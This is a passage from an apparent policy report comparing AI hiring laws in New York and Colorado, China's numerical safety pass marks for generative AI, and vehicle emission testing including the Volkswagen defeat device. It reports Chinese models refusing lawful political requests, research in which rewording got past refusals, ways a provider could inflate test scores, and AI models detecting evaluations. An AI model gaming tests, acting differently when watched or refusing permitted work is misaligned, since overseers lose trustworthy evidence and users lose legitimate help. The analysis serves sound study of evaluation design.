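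Enforcement may now become stricter. Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More analysts could find more faulty audits, but they would still need information from inside a company to establish that it should have had an audit.

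### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. Unlike the New York audit, the law covered age and disability, but it did not specify a statistic for measuring discrimination.

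The missing statistic matters because reasonable measures of discrimination can conflict. Suppose a job requires a licence, which 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B hold. A tool that selects exactly the licence holders makes no mistakes in either group, but its impact ratio for group B is 0.67, well below four-fifths. To raise the ratio to 0.8, the employer would have to select eight people from group B without a licence or reject ten licence holders from group A. A company would find no discrimination if it measured errors, but would find a reason to investigate if it measured selection rates. Whether the difference is unlawful depends on whether the job really needs the licence, which can't be determined from either statistic.

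The law gave companies some protection against this uncertainty by granting those that followed specified steps a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. For a company that used AI, the main steps were to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, review its systems every year and inform the people affected. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, except that the steps were written into the law itself.

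A second protection gave a company that had broken the law a defence if it had found the violation, for example through its own testing, corrected it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The law named two frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act. Both describe how an organisation should handle risk without specifying how large a difference between groups is acceptable. In practice, the protections would have turned a broad duty of care into a duty to follow certain processes.

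### From postponement to replacement

Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court in April 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

The legislature then passed a replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

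| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Impact assessments | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Protection for following a risk framework | Yes | No |
| Basis for a discrimination claim | The new duty, as well as older laws | Older laws only |

As of December 2026, Colorado's 2024 law seems to have been in force on paper since 30 June. Its replacement repeals it, but most of the new law, apparently including the repeal, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that the state was not enforcing the 2024 law.

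From January, an employer that uses software to influence a hiring decision must inform applicants beforehand. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant may ask how to correct inaccurate data and may request a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed before he acts. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and courts will divide liability between the software's developer and its user according to their fault.

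### Why Colorado changed course

Businesses criticised the 2024 law for its broad risk management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. When Governor Polis signed the law in May 2024, he worried about its effect on innovation and about states adopting conflicting rules. He also objected that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, and asked the legislature to reconsider this. He later convened a task force, and the replacement law contains many of its recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats.

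Supporters of the replacement argued in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people denied a job or housing because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. They also wanted a law that would not overburden businesses. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 law, also sponsored the replacement.

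None of these reasons was an inability to measure discrimination. The governor wanted intent to matter, so he would have objected to regulating results even with a perfect measure. The federal patchwork and the cost of paperwork would also have remained. The lack of measurements probably contributed indirectly, because an impact assessment costs more and protects a company less if nobody has specified what to measure or which result is good enough. But if measurement had been the main obstacle, Colorado could have kept the duty of care and required companies to report impact ratios using New York's existing formula.

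Colorado's legislature removed the duty to prevent discriminatory outcomes, and an employer can satisfy the new law by explaining a biased decision properly and reviewing it on request. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. The description does fit an applicant's new rights, which begin with a rejection.

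### Checking the new duties

Most of the new duties are easy to check. An inspector can see whether an employer gave notice, whether the explanation arrived within 30 days, and whether the company kept its records for the required three years.

It is harder to tell which software the Colorado law covers. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome. The employer that gave its software a weight of 30% to avoid the New York audit would almost certainly fall under the Colorado law. This closes much of the gap in New York's law, but companies can still dispute what is trivial. The attorney general may set presumptions and examples, and published draft rules on 6 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked him to narrow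 the draft presumption and give companies at least twelve months after the final rules. He had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, without defining them.

Human review will be the hardest duty to verify. The employer must offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 500 rejected applicants request a review and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 250 hours of staff time, and the law does not specify whether that is reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output. If reviewers confirm 98 of 100 rejections, the software may have been right in almost every case, or the reviewers may have deferred to it. An inspector could learn more by adding some deliberately wrong rejections and counting how many the reviewers reverse, but the law does not require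 employers to run such a test.

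## China's numerical pass marks for generative AI

Chinese authorities have set pass marks for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. For example, a provider has to show that at least 90% of its model's answers to a set of risky questions are acceptable. New York City, by contrast, told auditors which ratio to calculate but not what value was good enough.

### From the interim measures to a national standard

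The underlying duty is in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government bodies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and other people's rights, and make their services more accurate and reliable, but it contains no figures. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and an official filing. Authorities can inspect providers, order corrections and suspend a service.

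SAC/TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the figures six and a half months later in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. It is a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes it as a supporting document that gives the Article 17 assessment a clear standard. Providers were to test themselves against it and submit the report with their filing.

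The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists it as a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing procedure, which gives companies that need to file a strong reason to follow it.

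The individual figures also differ in legal weight. In the 2024 document, the pass marks were requirements, while the size of the question banks was only a recommendation. In the 2025 standard, the 90% mark for answers is in the main text, but the refusal rates, bank sizes and sampling rules are in an appendix "for reference".

### The tests in order

The first tests concern the training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the provider checks a sample, and it must leave the source out if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Later, people check at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and software checks at least 10% of the data. The software check has a high pass mark but is weaker than it looks, because a provider may use the same program to filter the data and to check them. For example, a forbidden slogan in an unusual spelling could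 get past both the filter and the check.

Next, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and updates it at least once a month. The provider asks the model a random sample of the questions and counts the answers that contain none of the risks.

The last two tests concern refusals. A model that refused every question would do very well on the previous test, because a refusal contains no forbidden content. The provider therefore also needs a bank of questions that the model should answer. These must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects that a cautious company might block.

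| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Forbidden questions | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Permitted questions | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

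These figures are the same in both documents. The 2025 standard adds that the question banks must cover every language and every type of output the service offers.

### The 31 risks

The risks fall into five groups, one for each paragraph of Article 4. The last column shows how many questions a bank must contain on each group.

| Group | Risks | Content | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, other prohibited content | 400 |
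| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 100 |
| Rights of others | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 140 |
| Sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 40 |

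The bans on subversion, separatism, and harming national security or the national image are plainly political. The bans on false information and "other" prohibited content can also serve political ends. Terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence are safety concerns in most countries. The second and fourth groups mostly protect individual rights.

Political content is therefore a small part of the list, but it seems to get more emphasis in practice. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the internet regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer, about half of them political. Both figures are at least ten times the published minimums.

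The 2024 document says providers should pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it includes no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. Zou and Zhang, researchers at universities in Australia and China, describe the interim measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. The tests fit that aim because they check what a model writes, but they are a poor guide to what a model might do as an agent with access to a computer.

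### How much a score of 90% proves

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from a large bank. The formula from the identity check example gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the model would probably answer between 88.1% and 91.9% of the whole bank acceptably. If the bank has only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, so the margin shrinks to about 1.3 points.

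A model slightly below the mark can pass by luck. If it answers 89% of a large question bank acceptably, it will reach 90% in about one sample in six. A provider that drew four samples and reported the best one would pass more than half the time.

A model can also fail completely on one subject and still have a high average. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern age discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. If gender and health also have 50 questions each, a model could fail every question on all three subjects and still score about 92.5% if it passes all the others.

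The margin of error applies only to questions from the same bank. A user might write in dialect, spread a forbidden request over ten messages or hide it in a poem. If the bank contains no such questions, the score doesn't measure how the model would respond to them. A score of 90% also doesn't mean that one in ten answers is unacceptable in everyday use, because most people ask for things like recipes and homework help rather than separatist material.

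### Who writes and marks the test

The provider writes the questions and the rules for judging the answers. Under the 2024 document, it could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

This gives a provider several ways to raise its score. The required questions add up to only 1,130, and the standard sets no upper limit on the size of the bank. If a provider added 10,870 easy questions, a model that failed every required question could still score about 90.6%. The standard requires the bank to be representative, and an official who read it would notice that many easy questions, but a few hundred would be harder to spot.

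The score also depends on how assessors judge the answers. Two honest people may disagree about whether a joke about a local official harms the image of the state. If 880 of 1,000 answers are clearly acceptable, 70 clearly unacceptable and 50 doubtful, the score can be anything from 88% to 93%. That range is wider than the margin of error from sampling, and it includes the pass mark.

The provider can also train for the test. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard does not require separate questions for training and for the final test. Suppose a model answers 99% of practised questions acceptably and 80% of new ones. If 60% of the sample consists of practised questions, the model scores 91.4% and passes.

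An outside check would catch some of this. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment account of regulators' audits, which focused on whether models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. An audit that uses the regulator's own questions is much better evidence than a provider's score, at least for the subjects it covers.

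### Approvals and refusals

According to Pan and Xu, 238 generative AI services completed the filing procedure in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Another 955 applications that run on approved models had completed a separate local registration. The pass marks have clearly not prevented companies from launching products. But these figures count only successes, so they do not show how many services failed or whether the tests made the services that passed safer.

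Researchers have learned more about what Chinese models refuse. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, and the foreign models refused at most 2.8%. The Chinese model that refused least was a version released before the interim measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased refusals, but Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that it did. The study is weak evidence about the tests themselves because three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, before TC260 published its pass marks.

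Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A judge who looked only for forbidden political content might accept that answer.

A later experiment bears more directly on the 5% limit on refusals of permitted questions. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The models also refused many requests to organise support for the government.

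Under the 2025 standard, models should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. A request about a lawful petition in Beijing does not seem to fit either category for refusal. A provider whose model refuses 86% of such requests can still stay under the 5% limit if its permitted questions about the political system only cover facts such as the number of members in the legislature.

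In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about a foreign country shrank from 62 points to about 20. But the models also evaded more often, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such evasions made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. The standard does not define refusal, so a provider might count an evasion as an answer.

Rewording a request also often got past a refusal. Liu and colleagues took a separate set of requests with authoritarian aims and used an automated search to reword each refused request up to 64 times. In preliminary results, the search obtained the requested help in 74.5% of the cases that the Chinese models had first refused in English. Across all the models, those that refused most were not the hardest to get around. A 95% refusal rate on questions asked once, in their original wording, is therefore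 weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a determined user.

Other researchers have built on the official list of risks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes a bank of 3,100 questions on the 31 risks, with a second version that adds common tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. *JailBench* (2025) expands the list to 40 risks. Both projects suggest that the list is useful, but that a thorough safety test needs harder questions than the standard requires.

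### What companies and officials gain

Even with these weaknesses, China's rules give a company launching a chatbot a published score to aim for, which the EU AI Act does not. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government and company rules, notes that the Chinese requirements specify both the minimum test data and the acceptable level of risk. An official can ask for the question bank, draw another 1,000 questions and count again. If the company reported 97% and the official finds 85%, the official can conclude that something is wrong without debating what "appropriate" means.

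The published figures have not removed all the guesswork. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a 2024 press report in which a company passed on its second attempt, after months of "guessing and adjusting". Specialised agencies now coach companies for the test, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). (Its title wrongly combines two tests, since the 95% refusal rate applies to a separate question bank.) To make the process easier, officials in Beijing offer companies individual guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In its introduction to the English translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that authorities can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and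 release new models quickly.

Chinese authorities are planning more standards. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported in November that the standards would cover the whole life of an AI system and respond partly to the fear that AI could escape human control. The reports it summarises give no figures or timetable. The same month, the market regulator said China had worked with other countries on a guideline for risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

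A pass mark for loss of control would be much harder to set than one for forbidden content. A tester can read an answer and decide whether it promotes separatism. But to find out whether a model would copy itself to another server, the tester has to build a realistic situation in which it could, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

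## Vehicle exhaust limits and the tests behind them

Long before AI, legislators set limits that industry could not yet meet. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90%. No car on sale came close, and engineers lacked the technology to comply, but they already knew how to measure exhaust in the laboratory. Decades later, regulators misjudged pollution from diesel cars because they relied on a similar laboratory test that did not represent ordinary driving.

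### The Clean Air Act of 1970

A 1965 law had tied exhaust limits to what existing technology could achieve, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounts this history in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

On 31 December 1970 Congress set limits on car exhaust without waiting for the technology to meet them. From model year 1975, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. From model year 1976, they also had to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. This was technology forcing, which *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines as setting a standard that nobody can meet with existing technology.

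In June 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converted the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and prescribed the test for measuring them. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Equipment collects the exhaust, and technicians measure each gas and divide its mass by the distance driven. Manufacturers therefore knew what would be measured, how it would be measured and what the limits were before they had a car that could comply.

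### The fight over a one-year postponement

The Act let the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year. He had to find that a postponement was essential to the public interest or public health, that manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet the limits, and that they had shown the technology was not available. He also had to find that studies by the National Academy of Sciences and other evidence did not indicate that it was available. Five manufacturers applied, and he refused them all in May 1972.

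The test results seemed to favour the manufacturers. They and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars, only one of which met both limits. No car had covered the 50,000 miles over which the limits applied. The EPA therefore predicted the result with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

For Ford's cars, the EPA calculated an average factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which implies that a car's hydrocarbon emissions fall as it ages. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass under the EPA's factor, with predicted emissions of 0.24 grams per mile, but clearly fail under the Academy's, with 0.75.

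The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA in February 1973. It found that the agency had not shown its predictions to be reliable, because they rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car with a converter tested mainly on Fords. The court also compared the harm that a mistake in either direction could do. A needless postponement would do little harm, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, while a mistaken refusal could disrupt an industry on which about one American job in seven depended.

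Ruckelshaus then granted the postponement but set interim limits. His decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), compares them with the other limits.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
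| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Even the weaker interim limits required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions to be 83% lower than those of uncontrolled cars. Ruckelshaus chose the California limits so that every car sold there would need a catalytic converter. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so manufacturers could learn to mass-produce converters without risking a national shortage of parts.

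He could postpone the limits in steps because they were numbers. When the EU postponed its robustness duty for high-risk AI, it had no robustness figure to relax for a year or tighten in one country.

The hearings also brought out technical knowledge. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit left an information vacuum by forbidding carmakers to share research on emission controls. Between 1972 and 1975, the EPA had to find out what was technically possible before it could decide on postponements.

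### The catalytic converter and the nitrogen oxide target

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe, coated with metals such as platinum. The first type helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA required fuel companies to make nearly lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974. Almost all carmakers installed converters in 1975.

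Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because they have to lose oxygen. A single converter can clean up all three pollutants only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel within a narrow range. Holding that ratio required an oxygen sensor and electronic controls, which most manufacturers adopted around 1980.

Meanwhile, Congress kept changing the deadlines. In June 1974 it froze the standards for model years 1975 and 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). A year later the White House (1975) proposed changing the limits for later model years, partly to save fuel and partly because converters themselves might endanger health. In 1977 Congress set a nitrogen oxide limit of 1.0 gram per mile from 1981, in place of the original 0.4. Manufacturers began to phase in the 0.4 gram limit nationwide only in model year 1994, 18 years after the first deadline.

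The Act still largely succeeded. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* reports that manufacturers had met the interim standards by the mid-1970s. MECA represents makers of emission controls, so it has an interest in praising the law, but the catalytic converters on nearly every new car support its account.

This success is weak evidence that a law can lead people to develop a missing measurement method. Carmakers and the EPA disagreed about how converters would age and how to convert results from older tests, but they agreed on what a gram per mile was. An engineer could test a new converter and see how far it was from the limit of 0.41 grams per mile. The engineer at the recruitment company has no agreed robustness test to show how far her system is from compliance.

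### How a laboratory cycle came to define emissions

A car pollutes more when the engine is cold, the road is steep or the driver accelerates hard. Regulators fixed these conditions in a driving cycle to get comparable results. The main American cycle, the FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes, covers 11 miles, includes 23 stops and never exceeds 56 miles per hour. The laboratory temperature must be between 20 and 30°C.

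These rules make the test fair between manufacturers. They also turned a legal limit of 0.07 grams per mile into a limit of 0.07 grams per mile on that cycle. The laboratory result was a proxy for pollution on the road. Manufacturers knew the cycle in advance and could design a car around it.

Regulators knew that this invited abuse and banned "defeat devices". EU law defines these as devices that respond to signals such as speed or temperature by making the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can normally expect. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage. The ban is hard to enforce with a laboratory test alone, because the test never creates the conditions in which a defeat device would weaken the controls.

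By the early 2010s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the limit for nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. The limit had fallen by 64% between the Euro 3 and Euro 5 standards, from 500 to 180 milligrams per kilometre, but the JRC concluded that tighter limits had not necessarily brought equal reductions on the road.

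### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how diesels performed under stricter American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for only about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three cars, labelled A, B and C. Car A had a filter that traps nitrogen oxides and periodically neutralises them. Cars B and C injected a urea solution into the exhaust to turn the oxides into harmless nitrogen and water. The engineers scanned each car for faults and found none.

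The researchers then drove the cars on five Californian routes with a portable measuring system on board. The system samples the exhaust, measures its flow and the concentration of each gas, and calculates the mass of each gas emitted per kilometre. The researchers also drove car B almost 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's regulator tested cars A and B on rollers.

The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions in milligrams per kilometre. The legal limit was 43.

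| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 22 | 16 | Not tested |
| Motorway | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| Los Angeles, city | 989 | 809 | 70 |
| Mountain road | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| San Diego, city | 1,480 | 675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco, city | Not tested | 815 | 53 |

Cars A and B easily passed the laboratory test. On the road, car A emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit and car B about 5 to 20 times. Cold starts do not explain the difference, because the road tests began with a warm engine and the laboratory test with a cold one.

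Instrument error does not explain the gap either. The engineers ran the portable system and the laboratory equipment on car B at the same time. The portable system measured 15 milligrams per kilometre when the laboratory equipment measured 18, and on the European cycle it measured 35 when the laboratory equipment measured 37. These differences are too small to explain how a car that meets a limit of 43 could emit 800.

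Thompson and colleagues could not determine the cause from outside. They suggested that car B might have an undersized catalyst, or software that used less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They also warned against generalising from three cars. But car C showed that a diesel could stay close to the limit on real city streets, though it emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road.

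WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Further investigation by regulators led the company to admit in September 2015 that its software detected the laboratory test, much as some AI models detect an evaluation. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. One clue it used was the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million diesel vehicles and has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

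### High emissions without a proven illegal device

Volkswagen's software explains only part of the gap. The ICCT (2017) reported that diesel cars and vans in 11 major markets emitted on average 2.3 times their nitrogen oxide limits on the road. This is lower than the JRC's figure of four to seven times, but the two figures cover different vehicles, limits and driving conditions. Both include cars that no court or regulator has found to contain an illegal device.

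A car can pass the laboratory test and still pollute heavily on the road, even without software that recognises the test. Many diesels return some exhaust to the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and produces less nitrogen oxide. Suppose a car returns less exhaust whenever the air is below 15°C, which the manufacturer says protects the engine. The laboratory is always warmer than that, so the test never detects the extra pollution. In a northern European city, the car could pollute more for most of the year.

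In July 2026 the High Court in London had to decide how much of this the ban covers. About 1.6 million claimants had sued carmakers, and the trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Stellantis. According to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026), the claimants alleged that almost every diesel from about 2009 to 2016 contained a prohibited device.

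The judge rejected most of the main allegations. She held that a defeat device must detect the official test and that its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better during that test, according to Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026), a summary from a set of barristers' chambers. Software that responds only to cold air would probably fall outside this definition, even if the car pollutes heavily in winter.

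The claimants' lawyers called the definition much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe and were considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The judge made a few findings against manufacturers, including one about a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars, though she found that the device did not make the emission controls less effective. Mercedes has told a London court that it owes nothing to customers who bought cars with defeat devices, because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

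The ban is hard to enforce because its definition depends on purpose. An instrument can show that a car emits 800 milligrams, but to find out why, someone has to examine the software and the reasons for its design. A limit that applies on the road avoids this problem, because a car that exceeds it fails whatever the cause.

### Europe's on-road test and its conformity factor

The European Commission had begun work on such a limit before the scandal. A working group spent two years comparing options and considered two promising: random driving cycles in the laboratory and road tests with portable instruments. Regulators already used portable instruments for lorries. Engineers therefore had a method for testing cars before 2015, but the law did not yet require its use.

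Europe chose the road test and applied it to new car models from September 2017. A car has to drive for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, with roughly equal shares of city, country road and motorway. Speeds vary from trip to trip, so a manufacturer cannot design the car around a single schedule. But the rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car may pollute more outside them.

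The laboratory limit for a new diesel car was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, the Commission multiplied it by a "conformity factor", which was 2.1 at first:

80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km.

A car that emitted 160 milligrams on the road therefore passed, even though that was twice the laboratory limit. Some allowance is reasonable because portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones. The Commission initially put that margin at 50%, which would justify a road limit of 120 milligrams. The other 48 of the 168 milligrams allowed were there to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The factor of 2.1 thus combined an estimate of measurement error with a political decision about how much extra pollution to accept. Later rules lowered it to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allow 114 and 88 milligrams.

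Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the original factor, arguing that the Commission had set the road limits too high. Courthouse News reported that the Commission had given in to industry pressure. In 2018 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled part of the regulation. An adviser to the higher court agreed in 2021 that the Commission had altered the limits illegally, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate*.

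The cities nevertheless lost because the higher court found that the regulation did not directly concern them, which meant they had no right to sue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, which worked on the case for the carmakers' association, explains that EU law did not stop the cities from restricting these cars on their own streets. The higher court dismissed the case without deciding whether the Commission had the power to more than double a limit that legislators had set.

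Measurements on the road and at the roadside have since shown that diesels approved under the on-road test generally emit far less nitrogen oxide than the first cars sold under the same 80-milligram limit. Some still exceed the limit in very cold weather or while they burn soot out of their particle filters. Manufacturers had better exhaust systems by then, but the main legal change was to the test, since the laboratory limit stayed the same.

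### Estimates of the health cost

Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles and ozone, which contribute to heart and lung disease. The study behind the ICCT's figure of 2.3 also estimated how many people died in 2015 because diesel vehicles, including lorries and buses, exceeded their limits. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition gives the results by region.

| Region | Deaths from all diesel nitrogen oxides | Deaths from the excess |
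|---|---|---|
| European Union | 28,500 | 11,400 |
| China | 31,400 | 10,700 |
| India | 26,700 | 9,400 |

Nobody can identify the individuals killed by excess emissions, so researchers estimate how much extra nitrogen oxide vehicles emit, how much particle and ozone pollution it causes, and how many additional deaths result from exposure to that pollution. Errors in these three estimates compound. If each could be 25% too high or too low, the EU figure of 11,400 deaths could be anywhere from about 4,800 to 22,300. This range is only an illustration, but it shows why the exact figure deserves less confidence than the conclusion that the excess killed thousands of people.

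The estimates also suggest that the largest penalties were not imposed where the harm was greatest. Cars and vans accounted for about six in ten of the EU's excess deaths, or some 6,800 in one year. In the United States, excess emissions from all diesel vehicles caused about 1,100 deaths. Lorries and buses had ten times the impact of cars, so cars caused only about 100 of those deaths. Yet Volkswagen paid most of its fines and compensation in the United States, because regulators there could prove that its software recognised the test.

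## Aircraft software and the failure rate no test can show

Carmakers could at least test whether a car met its exhaust limit, but no practical test can establish that aircraft software meets its equally precise limit on failures. Regulators therefore calculate failure rates for hardware and, for software, regulate how companies write and check it.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under US and European rules for airliners, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour.

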